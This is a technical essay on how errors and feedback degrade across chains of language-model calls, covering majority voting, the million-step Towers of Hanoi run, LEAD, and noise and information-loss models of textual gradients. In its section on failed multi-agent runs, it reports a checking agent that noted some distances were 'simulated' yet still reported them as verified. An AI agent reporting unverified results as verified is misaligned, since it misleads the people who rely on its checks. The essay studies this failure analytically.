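If a majority gate takes three inputs that are each wrong 5% of the time, and the gate itself fails 1% of the time, its output is wrong 1.7% of the time. Feeding three such outputs into another majority gate lowers the error rate to 1.1%, and with further rounds it settles just above 1%. The error no longer grows with depth, but it never falls below the last gate's own failure rate.

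Checks along the way stop errors from building up only if the parts are reliable enough. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, list the known limits. A three-input majority gate can clean up a signal only if it fails less than one time in six. Above that rate, repeated voting pushes the error towards 50%, which is no better than chance. Von Neumann's full construction, which had to compute as well as clean up, tolerated a failure rate of about 0.7% per part. Below the threshold, the number of parts has to grow only by a factor proportional to log(N/ε), where N is the circuit's size and ε is the acceptable error.

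A chain of language-model calls has an advantage over von Neumann's circuits because ordinary software, which practically never miscounts, can count the votes. If a language model does the checking instead, it is as fallible as the parts it checks. But several samples from one model may fail together, and the calculation above requires independent errors.

### How many votes does a chain need?

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to every call in a chain. The system samples each call repeatedly until one answer leads every other by a fixed margin of m votes, then passes that answer on.

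Suppose each sample is right with probability a, and every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer m ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer m ahead. The original has m more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (a/(1 − a))^m times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair, the odds that the right answer wins are

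(a/(1 − a))^m to 1

At 99% accuracy, a margin of three gives odds of 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. The table shows the smallest margin that gives a whole chain at least a 95% chance of having no errors.

| Accuracy of one sample | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 99% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 60% | 19 | 31 | 42 | 59 |

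The required vote margin, m, grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, so even very long chains need few extra votes if each sample is accurate. The average number of samples per step is about m/(2a − 1), where a is the accuracy of each sample. For a million steps, this is about 4 samples per step at 99% accuracy but 210 at 60%.

In this worst case, voting lowers accuracy if each sample is right less than 50% of the time. At 40% accuracy per sample, voting with a margin of three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and with a margin of ten, less than 2%. If the wrong samples disagree, the right answer can still win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common.

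The formula uses the accuracy at a particular step, so an average over steps can be very misleading. Suppose two models each average 99% accuracy over a chain of 100 steps. The first has a 1% chance of error at every step, and voting with a margin of three makes 99.99% of its chains free of errors. The second is always right at 99 of the steps and always wrong at the other one. All its samples at that step share the same mistake, so every chain fails no matter how many votes are taken.

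### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, so a single pass without voting would have contained roughly a thousand wrong moves. With a voting margin of three, the system made every move correctly.

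Software also rejected responses before the vote if they ran past 750 tokens, had the wrong format, or gave a new position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Length was a useful warning sign, because responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one of them, the model failed to account for a small disk lying on top of another, found three legal moves when there was only one, and contradicted itself repeatedly until it hit the token limit.

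Voting required more than three million calls, since each step needed at least three samples. Few steps needed more, so the first three rounds accounted for nearly all of the calls. The researchers estimated that using GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

Giving each call more steps would not have saved money, because two samples count as agreeing only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely do. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, asking each call for 1,000 steps would make a million-step task more than 10,000 times as expensive if the model is 99% accurate per step.

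The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The strategy in the prompt alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The researchers acknowledge that a short computer program can do the same, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out instructions for a very long time. Each call needs only the position of the disks and the previous move, so hiding the rest of the history removes nothing necessary. The right answer to every step is also known in advance, which let the researchers measure error rates on a sample of steps before paying for the full run.

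Most importantly, the errors were largely independent. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice. The full run contained some shared mistakes. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, which would almost never happen in a million steps if every step had an error rate of one in a thousand. In two of the wrong responses, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and put disk 13 on top of disk 2. Both responses gave the same illegal move but different new positions, so they counted as votes for different answers.

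*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work, describes the system as focused on "flawless execution of a known plan". Real work often requires finding the plan first. In a small extension, Meyerson and colleagues had the model calls split up multiplication problems themselves and vote on each split. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones.

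### When isolated steps leave no way back

Showing each call only the current position keeps earlier mistakes out of its prompt, which protects it from the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed. It also removes the evidence a later call would need to repair a mistake. If one call makes a legal but wrong move, the next call receives a legal position with little sign that anything went wrong. The repair rate r is then close to zero, so the chain's accuracy depends on the vote.

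*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle on which the vote fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two sides by sliding and jumping. The prompt again supplied a winning strategy. The table shows how often o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, completed the puzzle. LEAD is also the name of the paper's own method.

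| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Isolated calls with a voting margin of 3 | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Voting worked for more than a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi but failed within 195 moves in Checkers Jumping. Most steps in Checkers Jumping had an error rate near zero, but at n = 12 and above, o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. When it made these errors, it had usually chosen the right move but left one checker out of a long row of identical ones when copying the board. Extra votes could not help because most of the samples contained the same mistake.

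LEAD adds a check at these hard steps before the system commits to a move. It first samples the next move n times and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards any prediction that contradicts a move it has already made, and the remaining predictions vote on the current step until one answer leads by three votes.

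Starting earlier helps because some steps are hard only when the model starts with them. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Combining predictions from different starting points was the most important part of LEAD. Removing it cut o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from 76% to zero, while removing the look-ahead cut the rate to 28%.

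This second look takes many extra tokens. At n = 13, LEAD used about 7 million per solution, 4.7 times as many as plain voting. On one size of puzzle, it also did worse than plain voting, with the model Qwen3-235B succeeding 84% of the time instead of 100%. The method also misses errors when all the first samples agree on a wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first samples to 70 for the largest puzzles they gave to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B. And once LEAD commits to a wrong move, it discards any prediction that disagrees with that move, so the method lowers ε without raising r.

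A check that needs much less computation might have helped a lot. A board with a missing checker has too few cells, and a line of ordinary code can count them. Meyerson and colleagues' software checked in this way that all 20 disks were present, but Pushkin and Abbé's voting baseline did not discard suspicious responses. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that such filtering would catch mistakes the model makes consistently, though a count of the cells does not depend on the model's confidence. They tested neither this filtering nor their own suggestion of giving each checker a unique label. They also found that different models make mistakes on largely different steps, so votes from several models might share fewer mistakes.

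### Evidence that nobody used

Puzzles have known answers and clearly defined positions. To see what goes wrong in less orderly work, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together, mostly on research questions. A separate instance of Claude, a language model, read each run in full and recorded where the fault began, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded. No human annotators repeated the work to check agreement, so the figures are provisional.

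Faults usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run in the larger of two collections (88 runs). Most were either invented facts or poor decisions made despite adequate information. In 68 of all 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 others, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

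An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none removed the faulty state completely and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form and the run would still count as wrong in the repair model.

These figures do not show that the repair rate is zero. The sample contains only failed runs, and the annotator recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure, which excludes any fault that an agent had fully repaired. In several runs, agents repaired one error before a different one caused the task to fail. To estimate r, researchers would also need to count the errors in successful runs.

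The study is more informative about which checks could have worked. Returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restart would have repeated it. The annotator judged from the records that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 70 of the 95 runs, but nobody reran the agents with such a reviewer.

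The reviewer would need information that the original agent lacked or ignored. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that asking a model to correct its own reasoning does not reliably improve it without an outside source to check against. Obvious faults are also easier to catch than plausible ones. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents using deliberately broken tools flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a believable wrong value in only 59%.

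## Why does feedback become less useful as it travels back through a chain?

Several language-model calls rewrite criticism of a final output before it reaches the early calls of a chain. In the Chevrolet example, the advice no longer mentioned heavy-duty use by the time it reached the information extractor. Two mathematical models describe this decline. In the additive-noise model, the useful part of the feedback stays intact, but each step adds errors. In the information-loss model, each step removes some of the useful part. The models predict different rates of decline and imply different remedies.

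### Noise that adds up

Huang and colleagues use the additive-noise model to analyse feedback in TextResNet. After k hops, the feedback consists of a signal S, which stays the same, and the noise accumulated so far, N_k. Each hop adds new noise δ_k with a mean of zero and variance σ²:

N_k = N_{k−1} + δ_k

The model assumes that new noise is uncorrelated with old noise, so the variances add and each hop contributes σ². The variance is therefore σ² after one hop, 2σ² after two and kσ² after k, which gives

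SNR after k hops = (mean square of S) / (kσ²)

The ratio falls as 1/k. The table uses the earlier keyword example, with a signal of 2 and noise of variance 2.5 per hop.

| Hops | Noise variance | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 250 | 0.016 |

This decline is fairly slow, and more data can offset it. Averaging feedback from m questions divides the noise variance by m if the noise is independent across questions. A call 20 hops from the output therefore needs 20 times as many questions as a call one hop away to get the same SNR. Huang and colleagues collected feedback from eight questions per step. In real optimisers, the rewriting call has to look for what the criticisms have in common instead of calculating an average.

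Huang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in text do not add up like numbers, and they treat the model as a first approximation. The model also assumes that noise averages zero, but errors that all point the same way do not cancel. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that as medical text was repeatedly paraphrased, more and more outputs expressed greater certainty than the original. If every hop overshot by 1 point, the feedback would be off by 100 points after 100 hops. That is a mean squared error of 10,000, compared with 250 for the random noise in the table, and averaging over more questions would not reduce it.

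### Information that disappears

Chen and colleagues use the information-loss model to explain why they developed Textual Equilibrium Propagation (TEP), a method that improves each call with a local critic instead of sending criticism back along the chain. Their model measures feedback in bits of mutual information, which is how much a message reduces uncertainty about the change a prompt needs. If 16 changes are equally likely, a message that identifies the right one carries 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. A message that narrows the choice to four carries 2 bits.

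A message of B tokens carries at most κB useful bits, where κ is the most that one token can carry. If each rewriting keeps at most a fraction α of them, the information left after k hops is at most

κBα^k

Suppose a message starts with 40 useful bits and α is 0.9. Then at most 24 bits remain after 5 hops, 5 after 20, and a thousandth of a bit after 100.

Chen and colleagues derive two kinds of failure from this formula. Keeping 40 bits available at 20 hops would take a message about eight times as long, and at 100 hops nearly 38,000 times as long. They call this growth an exploding textual gradient. If a length limit prevents the growth, the useful content shrinks instead, which they call a vanishing textual gradient. This happens in their loop condition example, where a precise correction turns into general advice.

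Chen and colleagues assume a fixed α, so the exponential decline in this model is itself an assumption. Huang and colleagues make a similar claim about text travelling forward, but they base it on the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory.

Let U be the change a prompt needs, X the message a call receives, and Y the message it writes. If the call writes Y from X alone, someone who already has X learns nothing more about U from Y. So X and Y together contain exactly as much information about U as X does. They also contain at least as much as Y does on its own. It follows that

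I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X)

where I stands for mutual information. Rewriting a message cannot add information about the needed change. But the inequality allows a call to lose nothing, as it would if it copied the message word for word, so it does not imply any decay.

Exponential decay requires the strong data-processing inequality, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, extend from single steps to whole networks. It guarantees a minimum loss at each step:

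I(U;Y) ≤ η × I(U;X), with η below 1

After k such steps, at most η^k of the information remains. For a line that flips each bit with 10% probability, η is (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64, so at most 11% of the information can survive five such lines.

### When must a language-model call lose information?

In *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft-Matter Systems*, Attard (2026) lists three requirements for exponential decay. Each stage must depend only on the one before it, every stage must have an η below 1, and all the η values must stay under a single limit that is itself below 1. Without that common limit, each stage can lose a smaller share than the one before. If successive stages lost a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on of what they received, at least half the information would survive any number of stages.

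In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' TextGrad, each criticism call receives the input and output of the call under review as well as the previous feedback message. The extractor's input included the restated question about a medium-duty truck engine, so a criticism call could have restored that detail after the feedback had lost it. It could not have recovered "Big Block" from the input or output, because neither the question nor the keywords contained the term. The strong inequality can therefore limit only what the feedback adds to the call's input and output.

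Whether η is below 1 depends on how the call's tokens are selected. According to Polyanskiy and Wu, the strong inequality holds for a simple noisy channel if the channel cannot carry any message without a risk of error, which means that any two inputs share at least one possible output. A language model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely token, so it does not meet this condition. Its input determines its output, so two inputs that lead to different outputs stay perfectly distinguishable, and η is 1. Huang and colleagues ran the forward calls of three of their four pipelines at temperature 0, so the theorem does not give exponential decay for those calls.

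A call at temperature 0 can still lose information by giving the same output for different inputs. Huang and colleagues rely partly on this when they argue that summarising cannot be reversed. But repeating an irreversible step doesn't necessarily lose more information. For example, a rule that keeps only the first sentence of a message has nothing left to remove after it is first applied.

The backward calls in TextResNet sample at a temperature of 0.4, which gives every token at least a tiny probability unless the software removes unlikely ones. Any two criticisms could therefore in principle lead to the same text, so η is below 1, but possibly by a negligible amount. Polyanskiy and Wu show that for the bit-flipping line, η approaches 1 exponentially fast as messages get longer, because longer messages have room for repetition.

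Suppose one bit has to cross 100 of these lines. If it is sent once, almost no information about it survives. If each relay sends the bit 11 times and the next takes a majority vote, a relay gets it wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and 0.81 bits survive all 100 lines. This makes the message 11 times as long, but the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of lines.

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that messages must grow exponentially depends on keeping α fixed while B increases, but in this example α rises with B. The example is easier than real feedback, though, because it assumes that each copy of the bit is damaged independently. A language model that misunderstands a criticism will probably do so however often the message repeats it.

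### Removing noise or keeping detail

The two models can be compared in bits. If signal and noise both follow a bell curve, feedback with a given SNR carries ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits. In the table, both models have the same amount of information at one hop. The information-loss column assumes that 88% of the information survives each hop, a figure that TEP's depth test suggests at first sight.

| Hops | Additive noise (bits) | Information loss (bits) |
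|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.000002 |

Additive noise does more damage than information loss over the first few hops, the two are almost equal at around 20 hops, and information loss does far more damage over long distances. Additive noise does not cause exponential decay because the strong inequality does not apply to it in the required form. Polyanskiy and Wu point out that no η below 1 covers every case when the noise follows a bell curve and only the signal's average strength is limited.

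The additive-noise model also lets messages grow without limit. In the keyword example, the mean square of signal and noise combined rises from 6.5 after one hop to 254 after 100. Suppose each call had to scale its message back to a mean square of 4, much as a summary has to fit a word limit. The scaling would shrink the signal along with the noise, so the signal would keep only 62% of its remaining mean square at each hop. The SNR after five hops would be about 0.10 instead of 0.32, and from then on it would fall exponentially, even though each call adds the same amount of noise.

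Without such a cap, additive noise leaves the signal intact, so a filter that removed all the noise would restore the feedback completely. When information is lost instead, a filter may have nothing to remove. For example, "Improve retrieval of Chevrolet engine types" is true and relevant but has lost the detail "Big Block", and deleting parts of it will not bring that detail back. Collecting more questions also helps much less when information is lost. At 100 hops, additive noise requires 100 times as many questions to restore the information available at one hop, while a loss of 12% per hop requires about 300,000 times as many.

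Huang and colleagues use both models in the same paper. In Proposition 4.1, they state that when each call rewrites the text it receives, information about the original input decays exponentially with depth. TextResNet is meant to prevent this by adding each call's output to a shared record instead of overwriting earlier text. In Proposition 4.2, where they claim that a stop-gradient keeps noise bounded, they assume that noise adds up while the signal stays constant.

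Propositions 4.1 and 4.2 do not strictly contradict each other, since 4.1 is about text travelling forward and 4.2 is about feedback travelling back. But language models do the rewriting in both directions, and Huang and colleagues give no reason why it should destroy information in only one. The shared record does not explain the difference, because it stores what the calls produced on the way forward, while a language model still writes new criticism at every step on the way back. Huang and colleagues' annotators found both vague and misdirected messages in TextGrad's feedback.

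### How much survives a rewrite?

Experiments on ordinary messages suggest that how much is lost at each call varies widely. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed short work briefs through six calls, each of which saw only the previous message and had to restate all of it. Every brief contained 12 invented facts, such as who owned a ticket or when a job was due. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model from 2026, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six rewrites. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, between 61% and 82% survived, depending on the format.

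A constant α describes the small model's losses well when it wrote prose, but badly when it filled in a fixed form. When told to keep every fact and number in its prose, the model retained about 96% of the facts after one rewrite and 82% after six, a steady loss of 3% to 4% each time. When it had to fill in a fixed form in JSON, a structured data format, it lost 20% of the facts in the first rewrite but only about 1% in each later one.

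Zeng also replaced a correct name with a wrong one after the third rewrite. The wrong name survived three more rewrites in 83% to 100% of the small model's chains, depending on the format, and the change did not detectably damage the other facts. This fits the additive-noise assumption that old errors persist at full strength. The correct name survived about as often when Zeng left it in place. If rewriting drops true and false statements at similar rates, a message can lose much of its information without its SNR getting worse.

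Feedback calls involve a harder task than Zeng's relays because each must turn criticism of an output into criticism of the input that produced it. Zeng suggests that steep losses come from weak models or from stages that transform content, and cites a study of delegated planning in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages.

Translation also transforms text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate documents from English into another language and back again, up to 100 times. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B lost factual accuracy roughly four times as fast through Thai as through French. One article originally described a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell on a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it described a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused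 an explosion. The language model had both lost facts and invented new ones, so neither mathematical model describes the result on its own.

### A pipeline stretched from 4 to 20 calls

Chen and colleagues tested how a chain's length affects feedback. They started with a pipeline of four calls that analysed a programming problem, wrote code, wrote tests and refined the code. They then lengthened it to 8, 12, 16 and 20 calls by adding stages that reformatted the code, improved its documentation or checked its style. These stages were supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so that feedback passed through more calls while the task stayed the same.

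With ordinary TextGrad, the feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens in the 4-call pipeline to over 32,000 in the 20-call one, a 16-fold increase, or about 19% for each added call. Chen and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, with a factor of about 2.2 for every four calls, but at that rate the feedback would have reached about 47,000 tokens in the 20-call pipeline.

Accumulation alone could also produce an increase of this size. If every call passed on all the criticism it received and added a comment of fixed length, the total text across all messages would grow roughly with the square of the number of calls. Going from 4 to 20 calls would increase it 21-fold.

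Long feedback may still contain the necessary detail, but the next call has to find it. In the controlled tasks of *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), language models sometimes had trouble using even complete messages. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) explains that, by the data-processing inequality, messages made from a text cannot contain more information than the text itself, but a model that uses a long text poorly may do better with well-chosen messages. So the inequality does not show that summarising feedback is always a mistake.

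Chen and colleagues measured the share of calls that improved their output in response to feedback. When TextGrad summarised its feedback to control the length, this share fell from 36% with 4 calls to 5% with 20. TEP's share fell only from 37% to 33%, which suggests that most of the added calls still had something to improve.

A drop from 36% to 5% over 16 added calls means that each added call multiplied the share by (5/36)^(1/16), or about 0.88, on average. This factor could be α, the fraction of information that survives a hop, but a curve that falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of calls, looks very similar over this range.

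| Calls | Share at 0.88 per added call | Share in proportion to 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 36% |
| 8 | 22% | 18% |
| 12 | 13% | 12% |
| 16 | 8% | 9% |
| 20 | 5% | 7% |

The curves are never more than about four points apart. Chen and colleagues give only the first and last values in their text, with no margins of error, and five depths would be too few to tell the curves apart unless the measurements were very precise. Neither model includes a rule for converting bits or SNR into successful updates, so each could be made to fit by choosing a suitable conversion.

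A bigger problem is that the measure is a share of all the calls in the pipeline. The short pipeline had about 1.4 useful updates (36% of 4 calls), and the long one had 1 (5% of 20 calls). The number of useful updates therefore hardly changed, and most of the drop in the share comes from dividing by five times as many calls. Feedback that helped only the last call or two, however long the pipeline, would produce much the same pattern.

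Distance from the output does not quite explain the result. If a call's chance of improving depended only on that distance, the last four calls of the long pipeline would do as well as the four calls of the short one. Those four calls alone would make 1.4 useful updates, or 7% of 20, which is more than the 5% measured. The difference could be due to chance, or criticism of a faulty program may be little use to a call that only tidies up the program's style.

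A second test used feedback to improve answers instead of prompts. The tasks were arithmetic word problems with one to five levels of nesting, such as boxes inside crates inside pallets. As the number of steps rose from 4 to 12, TextGrad's feedback grew from about 3,000 tokens to over 40,000, or about 38% per added step, twice the rate in the coding pipeline. Summarised feedback did badly on the longer problems, with accuracy falling from 84% to 28%, while TEP's accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. However, accuracy on the whole problem does not measure how much information was lost at each hop.

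*QUIVER* (2026) nevertheless cites Chen and colleagues as having shown that textual gradients degrade exponentially with depth. To test this, researchers would have to record how often updates succeed for calls at each number of hops from the output. They would also have to check whether the advice behind each failed update was wrong or vague, since additive noise would produce wrong advice and information loss would produce vague advice.

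## How does a stop-gradient keep the noise in feedback bounded?

In the additive-noise model, each hop adds noise with variance σ², and the feedback carries all the accumulated noise upstream. A stop-gradient keeps that noise from going further. In TextResNet, a language model examines the criticism at every call, decides how much of it belongs to earlier calls, and can stop the feedback there, a process Huang and colleagues call causal routing. In Proposition 4.2, they state that if routing blocks noise with a fixed probability above zero at each hop, the variance of the noise stays below a limit that does not depend on the chain's depth.

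### Sorting criticism at each call

As in TextGrad, the software logs each call's input and output, and criticism of the final output then moves back through the chain. At each call, TextResNet does the following:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini by default, receives the call's role, prompt, input and output, a note on how the system later used the output, and the criticism that has arrived from downstream.
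2. The model writes two sections. LOCAL contains advice for improving this call's own prompt, and UPSTREAM contains advice for earlier calls.
3. The software stores the LOCAL advice until it next rewrites this call's prompt.
4. The software passes the UPSTREAM advice to the previous call, where the process starts again. If the section contains only the token STOP_GRADIENT, nothing goes further.

After a batch of eight questions, the software chooses one call and rewrites its prompt, favouring calls that have collected many LOCAL messages.

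Under the two main tests in the sorting model's instructions, a fault is local if the call did not follow its prompt and upstream if the input lacked what the call needed. The instructions also warn against hindsight bias, which here means blaming a call for not knowing a fact that was missing from its input.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with a pipeline of only a retriever and an answer generator. The table applies their three cases to the Chevrolet question, with the sorting model reviewing the generator.

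| Type of fault | Retrieved text | Generator's answer | LOCAL section | UPSTREAM section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Correctly names the Big Block | Small block | Advice on reading the text | STOP_GRADIENT |
| Upstream | Names only the small block | Small block | Empty | Advice on searching |
| Mixed | Contains part of what is needed | An engine that the text never mentions | Advice against inventing facts | Advice on searching |

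If the fault is in the generator, the stop-gradient keeps feedback from changing a retriever that worked correctly. If the fault is upstream, the LOCAL section is empty, so the generator's prompt isn't changed unnecessarily.

Handling mixed faults depends more on the sorting model's own judgement, because its formatting rules cover failures that are mainly local or mainly upstream, but not failures that are both. A model that follows the rules closely may pick one side and drop the advice for the other. Keeping local and upstream advice separate also depends on the call that rewrites the prompt, which sees the UPSTREAM advice but is told to ignore it.

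In the real five-part pipeline, the sorting model found no local fault in the answer generator, because its answer matched the hints. It sent a message upstream that hints must give the exact engine family named in the evidence. At the hint generator, it found a mixed fault. The LOCAL advice was to name engine families whenever the evidence did, and the UPSTREAM advice was to search for "Chevrolet Big Block heavy-duty engine". This is far more useful than TextGrad's advice to improve the retrieval of engine types. But feedback was not stopped at either call, so the example shows the benefit of splitting criticism and keeping it specific, not the effect of blocking.

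### Deriving the limit

The proof of Proposition 4.2 keeps the additive-noise model and adds a random event at each hop. As before, N_k is the noise in the feedback after k hops, and δ_k is the new noise from hop k, with variance σ². The new symbol Z_k equals 1 if routing blocks the noise at hop k, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. This gives

N_k = (1 − Z_k)(N_{k−1} + δ_k)

When Z_k is 1, the first bracket is zero, and both the old and the new noise disappear. When Z_k is 0, the noise adds up as it would without routing.

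To find the variance, square both sides and take the average, written E. The bracket 1 − Z_k is always 0 or 1, so squaring leaves it unchanged, and its average is 1 − p. If stopping is independent of the noise, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

E[N_k²] = (1 − p) × E[(N_{k−1} + δ_k)²]

Multiplying out the squared bracket gives three terms:

E[N_{k−1}²] + 2E[N_{k−1}δ_k] + E[δ_k²]

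The middle term is zero because the new noise averages zero and is uncorrelated with the old noise. A quantity that averages zero has a variance equal to its mean square, so the first and last terms are the variances V_{k−1} and σ². The result is

V_k = (1 − p)(V_{k−1} + σ²)

Starting from V_0 = 0, the first hop gives (1 − p)σ², the second gives (1 − p)σ² + (1 − p)²σ², and after k hops

V_k = σ² × [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^k]

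Each term is the noise from one hop. The newest noise has faced one possible stop, while the oldest has faced k. Adding up this geometric series gives

V_k = σ² × ((1 − p)/p) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

As k grows, the last bracket approaches 1, and the variance approaches its limit:

σ²(1 − p)/p

A stop removes everything that came before it, so the remaining noise comes only from hops since the last stop. With p = 0.2, there are four such hops on average in a long chain, so the limit is 4σ².

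In the keyword example, a stop probability of 0.2 would cut the noise variance after 20 hops from 50 to 9.9 and raise the SNR from 0.08 to 0.40, assuming the stops don't change the signal.

### How soon does the noise level off?

The table gives the noise variance as a multiple of σ².

| Stop probability p | 3 hops | 5 hops | 20 hops | 100 hops | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
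| 0.01 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 62.8 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 12.2 | 18.9 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 1.95 | 2.7 | 3.95 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

In short chains, the limit matters little unless stops are frequent. In the HotpotQA pipeline, feedback crosses three hops from the answer generator to the question rewriter, counting only the model calls. A stop probability of 0.05 would reduce the noise at the rewriter by about 10%, and a probability of 0.2 by about 35%. With stop probability p and k hops, stops remove roughly p(k + 1)/2 of the noise when pk is small.

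The gap between the variance and its limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − p at each hop. The variance reaches about two-thirds of its limit after 1/p hops and about 95% after 3/p hops, which is 15 hops when p = 0.2, 60 when p = 0.05 and 300 when p = 0.01. Huang and colleagues tested TextResNet on chains of up to about 20 calls. If p were 0.05, the variance would still be rising steeply at that depth, so a test of this length can show a plateau only if stops are fairly common.

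Proposition 4.2 holds for any p above zero, however small. If p were 0.001, the limit would be 999σ², which a chain without stops would take 999 hops to reach. Whether the noise stays low enough for the feedback to be useful depends on p, which Huang and colleagues do not estimate.

As indirect evidence, they report that the F1 score on HotpotQA rose from 46.2 to 47.2 out of 100 when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o as the sorting model. They consider this consistent with the proposition because a better sorting model should block noise more often. But the gain is smaller than the ±1.15 margin they report for the default setup. A stronger model may also write clearer criticism, which would lower σ² or strengthen the signal without changing p.

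### A limit on the average

Individual messages can still be very noisy when the variance is bounded. The equation for N_k describes what physicists call a random walk with resetting, in which a walker takes random steps and at each turn has a fixed chance of returning to the starting point. *Stochastic Resetting and Applications* (2019) shows that the walker's position settles into a stable distribution with a spike at the starting point. If very large steps are rare enough, the probability of finding the walker far from that point falls exponentially with distance.

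For feedback with p = 0.2, the spike means that a fifth of messages in a long chain contain no noise. The other four-fifths have an average noise variance of 5σ², so the variance across all messages is 4σ². If the noise at each hop follows the double exponential curve from the physicists' worked example, about 1.8% of messages have noise more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a bell curve with the same variance.

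Many of these very noisy messages have crossed many hops without a stop. With p = 0.2, about 1.2% of messages cross 20 hops without one, and their noise has the full variance of 20σ². Averaging the feedback from several questions reduces the effect of such a message, but a rewriting call that gives too much weight to one vivid criticism could still make a prompt worse.

The spike exists because the equation blocks all the noise at once. The wording of Proposition 4.2 suggests a filter that blocks or passes each piece of noise separately. If it blocks each piece independently with probability p, the variance is the same, because the variances of uncorrelated pieces add. But the distribution changes. With p = 0.2, fewer than 1% of messages in a long chain would be free of noise, but extreme errors would be rarer.

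The proposition also concerns the messages, not the prompts that result from them. In *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe the convergence of such optimisers in multi-call systems as "theoretically underexplored". They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the prompt changes in their own method become smaller over time. This is partly because the method reduces the number of edits it allows per round. Their proof covers systems in which several calls feed directly into a final one, so the feedback crosses only one hop and cannot build up.

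### Credit for rewards

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, offers a similar argument for routing. *Reinforcing 3D Understanding in Point-VLMs via Geometric Reward Credit Assignment* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares giving every part of an output the same overall reward with routing, which gives each part only the reward for its own accuracy. Routing removes the contribution of unrelated parts, which lowers the variance of the training signal if that contribution does not tend to offset the part's own. The result does not involve an equivalent of chain depth, so it supports routing in general but not a limit on accumulated noise.

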